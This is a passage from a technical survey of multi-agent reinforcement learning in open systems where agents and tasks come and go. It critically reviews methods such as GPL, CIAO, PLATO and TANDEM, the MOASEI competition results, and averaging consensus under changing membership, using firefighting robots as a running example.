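Four of the baselines were simpler learners. One used placeholders, another used a graph neural network, and the other two were versions of these that also received the predicted actions as inputs. Two further methods, MADDPG and DGN, train all the agents together, an approach the next section covers. Rahman and colleagues took one agent from each jointly trained team and put it among the unfamiliar teammates. The table gives average returns in the larger teams over eight training runs.

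| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-Q | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| GPL-SPI | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| Placeholders | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| Placeholders and predicted actions | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Graph network | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Graph network and predicted actions | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

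GPL scored highest in all three games. In foraging, the plain graph network came close, and only GPL-SPI was significantly better than the simpler learners. In Wolfpack, the same graph network did much worse than the learner with placeholders, so an architecture that accepts any number of teammates does not guarantee good play with more of them. The fairest comparison is with the graph network that also received predicted actions, because it had much the same information as GPL. Unlike that network, GPL splits the team's value and uses the predictions as weights. No baseline did only one of these, so GPL's advantage could come from either or both.

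In FortAttack, Rahman and colleagues attribute the gain to the pair terms. An untrained defender rarely hits an attacker and usually gets shot first, so it learns slowly from its own successes. GPL uses the same network for every pair, so when a teammate shoots an attacker, the learner also raises its estimate of the value of its own shots. They support this with a correlation of 0.85 between the learner's returns and the value it gives to a defender's shot at an attacker within range. Both quantities rose during training, so we would expect some correlation. Better evidence is that none of the simpler learners came to value having an attacker within a defender's range.

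### When some teammates are out of sight

In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) extend GPL to a learner that sees only its surroundings. The learner must estimate which teammates are present, where they are, what type they are and what they just did. Rahman and colleagues compare three ways of making these estimates.

The first uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks. One compresses what the learner has seen into a short list of numbers, and the other is trained to reconstruct the teammates' presence, positions and actions from that list. The second uses a variational autoencoder, which produces a probability distribution over such lists to represent uncertainty. GPL's value networks then take these lists as input.

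The third method keeps a set of *particles*, each of which is a complete guess about the situation. One particle might have robot 2 nearby and spraying and robot 3 absent. At each step, the method copies the more plausible particles, updates the actions, presence, positions and types in each copy, and weights each copy by how well it explains the new observation. Like a planner with presence variables, it needs a list of every agent that could ever be present. Rahman and colleagues used at most ten particles, too few to cover even the 32 combinations of who is present among five possible teammates.

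The tests used foraging, Wolfpack and a navigation game in which two agents must stand on two distant squares at the same time. The learner gains 1 if a teammate is on the other square and loses 0.2 if it arrives alone. The other square is usually out of view. If the learner has only one chance to step onto its own square, it should do so when the probability that a teammate is on the other exceeds 1/6.

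Both kinds of autoencoder did well in all three games. The particle versions did poorly, although their returns in foraging and Wolfpack rose with more particles. They were the most accurate at estimating which teammates were present, but worse at predicting what those teammates would do. Accuracy in predicting teammates' actions was the most closely related to returns, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that estimating which teammates were present contributed least to high returns.

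This is weak evidence against the idea that an agent must know who is present before it can predict what they will do, because the methods differ in much more than how well they estimate presence, and the researchers measured accuracy on only one recorded episode per game. A more direct test would tell one learner exactly who is present and measure how much its returns improve. The result may also depend on the game, since in the navigation game a teammate that is present but far from the other square is as useless as one that has left.

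All three methods need the full state and the teammates' actions during training, though not afterwards. This information is available in a simulator but not in a real fire. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes an ad hoc teamwork method that doesn't need it at any stage.

### A game-theoretic case for the pair terms

GPL splits the team's value into individual and pair terms to make the calculation quick. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) look for a justification beyond speed. They start from the *coalitional affinity game*, in which each agent assigns a value to every other agent and judges a group by the sum of the values it assigned to the members. A group is stable if no set of agents would do better by breaking away (a later section defines this exactly). Wang and colleagues let these values depend on the state and the agents' actions, and treat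 the learner's task as acting so that its temporary teammates would want to stay.

They assume that the learner sees the full state, that teammates do not adapt their policies to others, and that an agent contributes nothing after it leaves. They also require values to be symmetric, so that robot 2 gains as much from robot 3 as robot 3 gains from robot 2. Under symmetry, they treat keeping the team stable as equivalent to maximising the total value its members receive over time, so stability becomes an ordinary learning problem with that total as the reward.

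The theory has three main results. First, a solution exists if, in every situation, the agents have some joint action that gives each of them at least as much as it would get alone. This condition is guaranteed when no pair term is negative. Second, if the reward at each step is a sum of individual and pair terms, the long-run value is also such a sum, which is the form GPL uses. Third, an equation links the value of a situation to the values of those that may follow, so that repeated updates of the kind GPL makes converge on the solution.

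This justification is weaker than it may appear, because it assumes that the reward has the pairwise form. The results apply only to tasks with that form, which excludes a fire that needs three robots. Even when the reward splits into pairs, the long-run value may not. For example, suppose robot 3 can stop a fire from spreading to where robots 1 and 2 will work later. What those two achieve together then depends on robot 3's action now, but their pair term includes only their own actions. The stated assumptions do not exclude this case.

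The third result also covers only steps on which nobody new arrives. Wang and colleagues argue that arrivals are rare enough to ignore in practice, and in their tests learners performed about equally well whether or not their training included steps with arrivals. This supports leaving those steps out in the games they tested, but it would be less convincing for a system where newcomers arrive constantly.

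They used the theory to modify GPL, producing a method called CIAO. It keeps pair terms from going negative and adds a training penalty that pushes the individual terms towards the pattern symmetry requires. One version, CIAO-C, has a term for every pair, as GPL does. The other, CIAO-S, has pair terms only between the learner and each teammate, on the grounds that strangers who don't adapt have no relationship with one another. In the example above, CIAO-S would drop the 2.4 for robots 2 and 3.

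The learners trained on foraging and Wolfpack in teams of up to three, then played in teams of up to five and up to nine. CIAO-C beat GPL in most cases. CIAO-S tended to do better in the smaller teams and CIAO-C in the larger ones. A variant with negative pair terms did much worse. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory, but it is weak confirmation because forcing a learner to treat joint work as harmful should reduce its performance in any game that rewards joint work.

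The experiments do not test the idea of stability. Teammates left when their time was up, not because they were dissatisfied, so the learner could not persuade anyone to stay. CIAO's advantage suggests that its constraints make learning easier, but that could be true even if the explanation about willing teammates is wrong.

### Several learners among strangers

A fire service would normally send more than one robot. In *n-agent ad hoc teamwork*, several learners work with teammates they do not control, and the numbers of both vary. The variation is more limited than in GPL's tests. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each episode as starting with a team of fixed size, drawn partly from the learners and partly from the other agents. The team stays the same until the episode ends, so no agent has to cope with a teammate leaving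 partway through a task.

McAlinden and colleagues examine what information a *critic* should receive. A critic is a network, used only in training, that estimates how much reward to expect, so that each action can be judged against that estimate. Earlier methods, including the one in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), gave the critic information about the learners alone. Suppose the same action leads to a return of 10 with a skilled teammate and 2 with a clumsy one, and both teammates are equally common. A critic with no information about the teammate would estimate 6, so the action would look 4 too good with the skilled teammate and 4 too bad with the clumsy one. A critic that also receives the teammate's observations and actions could estimate 10 and 2, which would remove this noise.

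McAlinden and colleagues prove that both kinds of critic give the right answer on average if their estimates are unbiased. They also derive when the better-informed critic is less noisy, which depends on whether teammates who raise its forecast also raise the return from the action being evaluated. In their experiments, critics with information about the other teammates did as well as or better than those without it. The learners don't use this information after training, so the method can still work with strangers who share no information.

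Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, divide credit among agents using the rules behind the Shapley value, a standard way to share a group's earnings according to what each member contributes. One rule, called efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the group's total. To follow it, their "Shapley Machine" gives each learner the team's reward minus what the other agents' value estimates already account for. If the team earns 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the only other agent's estimated value falls from 12 to 5, that agent accounts for 12 − 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 and the learner receives 2.5. A second method, the "Banzhaf Machine", drops the efficiency rule and gives every learner the full 10.

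Each did better in some of their tests, which used a predator-prey game and battles from the strategy game StarCraft. Which one did better depended partly on in what way the teammates were new.

### How new is a new teammate?

In GPL's 2021 tests, the teams were larger than in training, but the teammates had the same types. The results therefore show that GPL can handle more teammates, but not whether it can handle new types. McAlinden and colleagues also draw their training and test teammates from the same distribution of types.

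The difference matters because a learner interprets a stranger's behavior using what it learned from earlier teammates. Suppose robot 2 in the earlier example comes from a service whose robots never attack large fires, but it approaches this one just as a familiar type would. GPL predicts that robot 2 will spray with probability 0.8, so the learner values the large fire at 12.5 and goes there. Without robot 2's help, the large fire is worth only 4.5, less than the 6.5 the learner would have got from the small one. The learner can correct its prediction as it watches robot 2, but in the foraging tests a teammate stays for only 15 to 25 steps.

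Rahman and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a separate test with teammates that the learner had not met in training. The test compares versions of GPL with two single-agent methods, DVRL and PPO, that do not model teammates.

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with a variational autoencoder | 0.80 | 23.32 | 0.17 |
| GPL with an autoencoder | 0.76 | 23.78 | 0.24 |
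| GPL-Q without either | 0.77 | 21.28 | 0.07 |
| GPL with ten particles | 0.61 | 18.12 | 0.02 |
| DVRL | 0.07 | 19.29 | −0.11 |
| PPO | 0.03 | 18.43 | −0.24 |

When the teammates were of familiar types, no method scored below 0.57 in foraging, and the best score in navigation was 0.96. With unfamiliar types, DVRL and PPO did very badly in foraging and lost points in navigation, where even the best version of GPL scored only 0.24. Unfamiliar types did less harm in Wolfpack, where DVRL and PPO scored about the same as the particle version. Modelling teammates therefore helped with unfamiliar types, but how much depended on the game, and scores still fell sharply where the learner had to guess what an unseen teammate was doing.

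Wang and colleagues also included such a test in 2024. The training and test teammates had one type in common in one condition and none in the other. CIAO did better than GPL overall, and the version with pair terms only between the learner and its teammates performed better with new types than the version with all pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that relationships among the teammates may be unnecessary detail in this problem, but they don't settle on an explanation. A learner with fewer terms may have less opportunity to memorise how particular training teammates interact.

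The 2026 experiments tested learners with two kinds of unfamiliar teammates. The first kind came from the same training algorithms as the learners' earlier teammates but from different random starting points, so they might have settled on different habits, or *conventions*. The second kind were new *types*, produced by two algorithms that differed from the three used to produce the training teammates. When Wang and colleagues built their methods on POAM, an earlier algorithm for this problem, the Shapley version did best with new conventions in all but one scenario, while the Banzhaf version was as good or better with new types in most cases. The best method may therefore depend on the kind of unfamiliar teammate. The margins of error were wide, partly because each score averages over different numbers of learners.

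Even the new types in this test were agents trained to play the same game well. Different algorithms don't always produce different behaviour, and none of these policies had a purpose or ability that the researchers had not built into the game. Some researchers deliberately generate diverse teammates for training. This should cover a wider range of behaviour, but still only what the generating method can produce, so tests with teammates from an independent source remain necessary.

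### Language models as teammates

Large language models are trained on text about many kinds of behaviour, so one might be able to work with an unfamiliar teammate without having trained alongside a similar one. *ReCollab* (2025) uses a language model for GPL's first step, inferring what kind of teammate the agent faces. The system also retrieves recorded examples of past behaviour for the model to compare with current observations, and this retrieval made its performance more robust.

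After recognising a teammate, an agent must also adapt its own actions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) cites studies in which language-model agents struggled to adapt as their teammates' behaviour changed, and sometimes revised their beliefs without changing what they did. GPL cannot have this second problem, because it uses its predictions as weights when it calculates the value of an action. If it assigns a lower probability to robot 2 spraying the large fire, the value of joining in falls.

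*NestRL* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between the two approaches. Its method trains an agent with partners that adapt to it, and the paper compares that agent with ProAgent, a language-model agent without such training. ProAgent succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt, and 89% of the time with adaptive partners that all had the same capabilities. When the adaptive partners had different capabilities, its success rate fell to 33%, while the NestRL agent succeeded 77% of the time. ProAgent did well when its partner could follow its lead, but struggled when it had to work out what the partner could do and adjust.

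The trained agent had the advantage of practice with adaptive partners, and newer language models may do better than the one tested. The comparison also concerns adaptation to a partner, not to arrivals and departures, although a change of membership can pose the same difficulty. When a helicopter replaces a ground robot, for example, the learner has to recognize that its new teammate has different abilities and adjust its own role.

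## Training a whole team when agents and tasks come and go

A fire service that owns all its robots can train them together instead of preparing each one to work with unfamiliar teammates. The robots then all learn at the same time. They usually share one reward, which makes it hard to tell whether any one robot's action helped.

Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) addresses the credit assignment problem for a single learner. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) splits this problem into temporal credit assignment, which connects a reward to the earlier actions that led to it, and structural credit assignment, which divides a joint result among the agents. Both become harder when the team changes between the action and the reward.

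### A robot that leaves just before the fire goes out

Suppose a fire has intensity 4, each spray lowers it by 1, and putting it out earns the team 8, with a discount factor of 0.9. Robots 1 and 2 both spray at step 1. Robot 2 then leaves because its tank is empty. Robot 1 sprays alone at steps 2 and 3, which puts the fire out. There are at least three ways to value robot 2's spray.

| Rule for assigning credit | Value of robot 2's spray |
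|---|---|
| Count only rewards that arrive while robot 2 is present | 0 |
| Count all the team's later rewards | 8 × 0.9² = 6.48 |
| Subtract what the team would have earned without the spray | 6.48 − 5.83 = 0.65 |

Training software applies the first rule if it treats a robot's departure as the end of that robot's episode. Robot 2 then learns that spraying its last suppressant is worthless, even though doing so made the reward arrive one step earlier.

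Counting all later rewards avoids that mistake but makes it hard for robot 2 to learn the value of its action. If robot 2 had done nothing, robot 1 would have put the fire out at step 4, and robot 2 would still have been credited with 8 × 0.9³ = 5.83. That is only 0.65 less than it gets by acting, and it has to detect this difference among everything else that affects the team's score after it leaves.

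The last rule isolates that difference, and researchers call the result a *difference reward*. Computing it requires a simulator that can replay the step without the spray, and its value depends on how the fire behaves. If the fire would have burned out before robot 1 could finish alone, robot 2 should receive at least the full 6.48 for its spray.

Arrivals cause the opposite error. A robot that arrives at step 3 and does nothing still receives 8. New tasks can also distort the signal, because a new fire that burns out lowers the reward of every robot, including those that could not have reached it.

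### Which assumptions fail

Most learning methods rely on assumptions that openness can violate. Saleh Abadi and Soh judge whether each of seven kinds of change breaks an assumption or only complicates it. One of these assumptions is the *Markov property*, which says that what happens next depends only on the current state and actions.

| Change | Fixed set of agents | Fixed set of tasks | Stable rewards | Markov property |
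|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents join or leave for good | Breaks | No effect | Breaks | No effect |
| Agents leave and return | Complicates | No effect | Complicates | Complicates |
| Tasks appear or end for good | No effect | Breaks | Breaks | No effect |
| Tasks vanish and return | No effect | Complicates | Complicates | No effect |
| Abilities change | Breaks | No effect | Complicates | No effect |
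| Preferences change | No effect | No effect | Breaks | Complicates |
| Goals change | No effect | Complicates | Breaks | No effect |

A change in an agent's abilities breaks the assumption of a fixed set of agents because a robot with a bigger tank is, in effect, a different robot. All seven changes also undermine the assumption that the same action in the same state has similar results.

Several of these failures depend on what the learner includes in the state. In the two-robot example from the section on decision models, spraying puts the fire out with probability 0.8 if robot 2 joins in and never if robot 2 is away. A learner whose state leaves out robot 2 sees the same action in the same state give different results. Recording who is present makes the results consistent again. The credit problem remains even when the model is correct, because the better state does not show how much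 robot 2's last spray contributed.

### Two standard methods in a changing wildfire

Saleh Abadi and Soh tested two widely used algorithms, DQN (deep Q-network) as an example of temporal credit assignment and MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) as an example of structural credit assignment. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. MAPPO gives each robot a policy and adds a critic, which uses information about the whole situation to estimate the result. The *advantage* is the actual result minus the critic's estimate, and a positive advantage makes the action more likely in future. After training, the robots act without the critic. Researchers call this arrangement *centralised training with decentralised execution*.

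The test used a 3-by-3 grid with three robots and two medium fires. Both algorithms trained for 160,000 episodes in each of five versions: one closed, three open in a single way each, and one open in all three ways. Both received the most reward in the closed version and the least in the fully open one. Changes in the robots' equipment reduced reward less than changes in which robots or fires were present. In the open versions, training errors fluctuated more and training took about 1.2 times as long to settle.

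Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that openness causes credit to go to the wrong actions. They may be right, but their results don't rule out other explanations. A team whose members keep leaving to refill can put out fewer fires even if it learns perfectly, and random departures make rewards harder to predict under any method. The size of the reward is also a poor measure of how well a team copes. In the *PLATO* experiments described below, the best method scored 12 in the closed setting and 149 in the most open one on the same grid, because new fires gave the robots more chances to earn rewards. A better test would be to train the same algorithm twice, once with the ordinary team reward and once with difference rewards from the simulator. If wrong credit is the problem, the second version's performance should drop less when the system opens.

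They also cite an experiment in which a team trained to cover an area took about 50% longer after losing one member and nearly three times as long after losing two. A team of three would slow down by about that much even if the remaining members divided the work perfectly.

To run DQN and MAPPO at all, Saleh Abadi and Soh used placeholders for missing agents and tasks (*padding*), as some of GPL's rivals did, and blocked actions that were currently impossible (*masking*). This approach caps the number of robots and fires, and they call it "a workaround rather than a solution".

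### Choosing from whatever tasks exist

Anil, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *MOHITO*, address the limit on the number of tasks. Their usual example is ride-sharing, where passengers appear without warning and give up if nobody collects them. Every new passenger gives the drivers new actions, so a network with a fixed list of outputs does not fit the problem.

*MOHITO* uses a *hypergraph*, a graph whose links can join more than two points. Each link joins one agent, one task and one action, such as driver 1, a particular passenger and "pick up". When the passenger leaves, the links that include the passenger disappear, and a new passenger brings new links. The network scores the links that exist, so it needs no fixed list of actions. Treating the action as a separate point is useful when one task allows several actions, as when a driver can accept, collect or drop off the same passenger.

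The hypergraph could also represent changes in the set of agents, but Anil and colleagues designed and tested the method for changing tasks. In *PLATO* (July 2026), Saleh Abadi and colleagues aim to handle both kinds of change. Their method uses a *pointer network*, which selects one of its inputs instead of an item from a fixed list.

A robot using PLATO first summarises the team. For each feature, such as the amount of suppressant, it computes the mean, variance, minimum and maximum over the robots present. Three tanks at levels 2, 1 and 0 give 1, 0.67, 0 and 2. The summary therefore has the same length for any number of robots. A small network turns it into a list of numbers called the *query*, written q. Another small network turns the features of each fire x into a *key*, kₓ, and there is one more key for doing nothing. The score of each option is

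uₓ = v · tanh(W₁kₓ + W₂q)

where v, W₁ and W₂ contain numbers learned in training. The method then makes the probability of each option proportional to e raised to its score. If a large fire scores 2, a small fire 1 and doing nothing 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the large fire goes out, the other two become 0.73 and 0.27. The small fire is still 2.7 times as likely as doing nothing, because neither score has changed.

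Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that adding or removing a task never changes the robot's relative preference between two others, as long as those two tasks' features and the team stay the same. They present this as a strength, but it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose robot 1 can reach fires A and B, and robot 2 can reach only A. Fire A needs both robots, and B needs one. Robot 1 should go to A. If fire C then breaks out within reach of robot 2 alone, robot 2 may go there, and B may become the better choice for robot 1. But PLATO keeps robot 1's relative preference between A and B the same until something about the robots or those two fires changes.

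The summary also loses information about the team. Suppose one team has a strong robot with a full tank and a weak one with an empty tank, and another has a strong robot with an empty tank and a weak one with a full tank. The two teams have identical statistics for strength and for suppressant, but only the first has a strong robot that can fight the fire now. The statistics also omit the number of robots. Doubling a team by adding an exact copy of each member leaves all four statistics unchanged, even though a fire may need three robots rather than two. The robots' positions may give some clue to the team's size, but the network has to learn to infer it. One of the paper's proofs about changing teams applies to a different design, in which each robot weighs its teammates individually from its own point of view.

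### PLATO on familiar and unfamiliar grids

The experiments used the wildfire simulation from the MOASEI competition, with robots in fixed positions and episodes of 100 steps. Putting out a fire that needs s robots earns a reward of 2ˢ, as in the competition, and letting it burn out brings a penalty of 2ˢ. In the most open setting, fires both spread and break out at random, and a robot that has left has a 60% chance of refilling at each step.

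Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared PLATO with MOHITO, two methods that pass information between agents over a graph (DGN and DICG), and simple rules. The table gives average scores in the most open setting. The last two columns give scores for methods trained on the 2-by-3 grid and then tested on a larger one without further training.

| Method | 2×3 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 2×3, moved to 3×3 | 2×3, moved to 4×4 |
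|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 76.1 | 80.5 | 149.4 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| DICG | 70.8 | 40.8 | 74.4 | 25.3 | 48.7 |
| DGN | 69.1 | 31.6 | 64.2 | 27.2 | 44.9 |
| MOHITO | 58.2 | 47.2 | 33.9 | −4.6 | 23.2 |
| Fight the most intense fire | 63.1 | 13.9 | 80.6 | – | – |
| Fight the least intense fire | 64.0 | 37.4 | 49.4 | – | – |
| Act at random | 34.5 | 0.9 | 35.5 | – | – |

PLATO was clearly the best method on grids it had trained on. On the 4-by-4 grid it scored 149. The next best method, a simple rule of fighting the most intense fire, scored 81. The other three learning methods did worse than that rule, and MOHITO did no better than acting at random. All the learning methods had the same number of trials to tune their settings, but the low scores suggest that some of these methods were a poor fit for the task. PLATO's lead over the simple rule is therefore more informative than its leads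 over the other learning methods.

PLATO did much worse when it moved from the smallest grid to the 3-by-3 one. It scored 5 there, while DGN, a 2018 method, scored 27. PLATO's scores on the 3-by-3 grid varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28. DGN and DICG both use padding, so a design without an upper limit did not guarantee better results on a new grid.

It did better in other transfer tests. With random outbreaks but no spreading, it scored 81 on the 3-by-3 grid after training on the 2-by-3 one, while DICG scored 61. When trained on the 3-by-3 grid and tested on the 5-by-5 one, it beat the other learning methods in all three open settings. The transfer results are mixed, and Saleh Abadi and colleagues don't explain the failure in the most open setting.

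The lack of memory may partly explain PLATO's two weak transfer scores. A version with a memory of earlier steps raised them from 5 to 18 and from 14 to 38, although it did no better on familiar grids. A robot without a memory cannot tell whether a missing teammate left one step ago or ten, and has to judge from the fires and robots it sees now. Even with memory, PLATO's average stayed below those of DGN and DICG.

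None of these moves tested a larger team than the one that had trained. The same three robots played on the new grids, and the six robots on the 4-by-4 grid had trained there as a team of six. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that PLATO produces a valid set of probabilities for any number of robots, but they did not test whether it chooses well with more robots than it trained with. Rahman and colleagues did test this for GPL.

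### One critic, two views

MAPPO and PLATO both train with a critic that is given more information than the robots will have when they act. This can teach a robot to rely on a plan that it cannot carry out using only its own information. In the wildfire test in *TANDEM* (October 2026), a robot sees where its teammate is but not how much suppressant the teammate has left or how quickly tanks refill. A critic given those two facts may reward the robot for joining an attack at exactly the right moment, which the robot cannot recognise.

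Saleh Abadi and colleagues therefore make the critic estimate the expected reward twice at each step. The *global* estimate uses the whole state, and the *local* one hides whatever the robot cannot see. Both learn to predict the same target, which is calculated from the global estimate. Each gives its own advantage, A_G or A_L, and a *gate* decides how to combine them:

g = tanh(max(0, −A_G × A_L) / m)

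A = g × A_G + (1 − g) × A_L

Here m measures how much the product of the two advantages typically varies. If the advantages have the same sign, g is 0 and the robot learns only from the local one. If they have opposite signs, g rises towards 1 as the disagreement grows, and the robot learns increasingly from the global one.

For example, suppose robot 1 sees robot 2 beside a fire and the local estimate is 4. The global estimate is only 1 because it includes the fact that robot 2 is almost out of suppressant. Robot 1 sprays, and the result is worth 2. The local advantage is 2 − 4 = −2, which penalizes robot 1's spray for a shortfall caused by robot 2's nearly empty tank. The global advantage is 2 − 1 = +1. With m equal to 1, g is tanh(2), or about 0.96, and the combined advantage is about +0.89. Robot 1 rightly becomes more likely to spray in such a case.

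The gate corrects small disagreements less reliably. If the local advantage is −0.5 and the global one is +0.5, g is only 0.24 and the result is about −0.26, so the robot still learns from a value with the wrong sign. Saleh Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the gate does nothing if both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The experiments compared TANDEM with six established methods, including MAPPO, in nine setups. Three involved finding targets with short-range sensors, three involved sampling an area with noisy sensors, and three involved wildfires. TANDEM had the highest average in eight setups and was significantly better than all six rivals in five. Its lead over all six was not significant in either of the two open wildfire setups. The table compares TANDEM with its two strongest rivals in those two setups, and with versions of itself that always use the local advantage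 (gate closed) or the global one (gate open).

| Wildfire setup | TANDEM | Gate always closed | Gate always open | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 19.7 |
| Open | 290.1 | 272.6 | 288.0 | 251.5 | 284.5 |
| More open | 306.6 | 309.8 | 298.0 | 315.3 | 290.5 |

Removing the gate, so that the robots learned from the local advantage alone, lowered the score in the open wildfire by 17.5 points. It made no significant difference in the other eight setups. In the more open wildfire, where we would expect the gate to matter at least as much, the score rose slightly without it.

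Using the global advantage everywhere (the column for the gate held open) did about as well as the gate in both open wildfires and significantly better in one of the target-finding setups (9.1 against 6.9), which further weakens the case for the gate. The open wildfire result therefore suggests that the robots benefit from global information in training, but not that switching between the two advantages is better than using the global one throughout.

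TANDEM also beat MAPPO in the closed wildfire, where the gate never opened, so the gain there must come from something other than the gate. The most likely source is the design of the critic, which processes each robot and fire separately. Saleh Abadi and colleagues say that a comparison using the same critic without the gate has not yet been done.

The critic accepts any number of robots and tasks. In the experiments, however, each robot's policy also received an identifier, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that robot. A newcomer has no place in this list, so the tested version still limited team size.

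### The MOASEI competition

Besides wildfires, the MOASEI competition covers ride-sharing and cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity track, defenders protect a computer network from attackers while agents on both sides lose and regain their connection.

In 2025, Patino and colleagues ran each entry 256 times on layouts that the teams had not seen. The wildfire track received three entries.

| Wildfire policy | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 (most open) | Total |
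|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran (image-style network) | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 | 11.41 |
| Markov Mayhem (graph neural network) | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 | 11.36 |
| Rule: fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 | 11.35 |
| BIT Student (language model) | 3.75 | 3.97 | Crashed | 7.71 |
| Rule: fight the largest fire | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 | 4.98 |
| Act at random | −1.23 | −2.38 | −4.27 | −7.88 |

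The two winners did not differ significantly from each other or from the rule of fighting the smallest fire. On the first two layouts, the graph-network entry also spent almost the same share of its actions fighting fires as the rule did (71% and 72%), so it may have learned something close to the rule. On the most open layout, every policy that ran lost points.

Judging by the scores, the graph networks adapted to agents dropping out about as well as a one-line rule, though the report concludes that they adapted well. The language model repeatedly revised a policy based on how the previous version had performed. It did not choose actions during the fires, so its low score is little evidence of how well language models would choose those actions.

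The only cybersecurity entry, Zana Cyber, scored 1,516 and the best simple rule scored 1,374, but the difference was not significant. Zana Cyber repaired parts of the network less often than the rule did and spent more time checking their condition. All the policies lost ground to the attackers as the runs went on.

The single entry in 2026, from a team called DLC, was a ride-sharing planner that worked out new routes whenever a passenger appeared. Patino and colleagues ran it 213 times. It delivered 13.6 passengers on average, compared with 15.4 for the best greedy rule and 10.8 for the best rule that served passengers in order of arrival. Its passengers waited slightly less than the greedy rule's (24 steps against 25) but rode for nearly three times as long (35 against 12). The organisers see it as evidence that replanning can work when tasks change. But the greedy rule did better on two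 of the three measures, so the result does not show that replanning was worth the effort. The report says that one entry cannot support broad conclusions about planning or learning.

### How far the wildfire results generalise

Simple rules did well in both the 2025 competition and the *PLATO* experiments, but not always the same rules. In the competition, fighting the smallest fire was far better than fighting the largest. In PLATO's most open setting, the similar rule of fighting the least intense fire won on the 3-by-3 grid but lost on the 4-by-4 grid. A change of layout may also reverse the order of two learning methods, as happened when PLATO moved to a new grid.

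The scores also can't be combined across studies. The penalty for a burnt-out fire is 1 in the 2025 competition but up to 4 in PLATO's tests, so a score of 11 in one can't be compared with 149 in the other. The studies had few opponents in common. The *TANDEM* experiments did not include PLATO, MOHITO or any simple rule. The lack of a simple rule matters because one matched the best competition entries and beat three of the four learning methods on PLATO's largest training grid.

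Both *PLATO* and *TANDEM* report results from a single training run of each method. The significance tests compare the trained policies on many test episodes, so they account for random variation in the fires but not in training. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different starting points. The 17.5 points that TANDEM lost without its gate might shrink or vanish over ten training runs, and so might some of PLATO's smaller leads. PLATO's lead on the 4-by-4 grid is probably too large to vanish.

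The tests also cover only a narrow kind of openness. Robots leave when their tanks are empty and return in the same role. No robot leaves for good, and no new robot joins. PLATO's tests involved at most six robots, compared with the 50 in Eck and colleagues' planning experiments. *TANDEM* also used two tasks from an independent simulator, but their teams and targets were not open, so its evidence about openness comes only from the wildfire tests. Eck, Soh and Doshi helped write the papers on MOHITO, PLATO and TANDEM as well as the competition reports, so the people who designed the methods also helped design the test.

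Even this narrow test shows that a network able to accept any number of fires will not necessarily handle them well, since PLATO's score dropped to 5 points on a slightly larger grid. PLATO scored 149 points on a familiar grid, which shows that training a team together can work much better than a simple rule, at least when the robots face the kind of fire they trained on. The existing simulator could be used to test whether this would still work with a seventh robot.

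## Reaching agreement when the participants keep changing

A firefighting team may want to know how much suppressant its robots have on average, even though no robot can see the others' tanks. The robots can compute this without a central controller by exchanging numbers with their neighbours until they all hold the average. Control theorists call this the *average consensus* problem. In the simplest method, known as *gossip*, two robots at a time replace their numbers with the average of the two.

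Suppose three robots start with 2, 4 and 12 units. If the first two gossip, the values become 3, 3 and 12. If the second and third then gossip, the values become 3, 7.5 and 7.5. Every exchange leaves the total at 18, so with enough exchanges all three values approach 6, the correct average.

The robot that brought 12 units then leaves. The other two still hold 6 each, but the average of their inputs, 2 and 4, is 3. More gossip won't help, because they already agree. The third robot added 12 to the total and took only 6 away, so a surplus of 6 remains. If a new robot arrives with 9 units, the three will settle on 7, although the true average of their inputs is 5.

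### What convergence means when the target moves

In a closed system, an averaging algorithm converges if every agent's value gets as close as we like to the average and stays there. In an open system, each arrival or departure can move the average, so the agents' values may never settle at it. As Hendrickx and Martin (2017) argue in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, an algorithm that is roughly right most of the time may then be preferable to one that would be exactly right if the changes stopped.

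The usual way to measure convergence also fails when the number of robots changes. Convergence means that the distance between two lists of numbers shrinks, and we normally calculate this distance by subtracting one list from the other. When a robot leaves, the list (6, 6, 6) becomes (6, 6), and we cannot subtract lists of different lengths.

*Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (Franceschelli and Frasca, 2019) deals with both problems. Its moving target is the set of values at which the agents would settle if the membership, links and inputs all stopped changing at that moment. To compare lists of different lengths, the paper matches up the agents that appear in both and compares every other agent's value with zero. It divides the resulting distance by the square root of the number of agents, so that a team does not appear less accurate just because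 it is larger.

Treating a missing agent's value as zero makes the distance depend on the units. When a sensor that reads 27 °C leaves, its departure counts as a change of 27, but it would count as a change of 300 if the reading were in kelvin.

### Arrivals and departures as disturbances

Franceschelli and Frasca treat each change of membership as a bounded push away from the target. Their theorem has four conditions:

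- While the membership is fixed, each step multiplies the distance between any two possible sets of values by at most γ, a number below 1.
- The target moves by at most B per step.
- Newcomers start close enough to the target to add at most H to the error.
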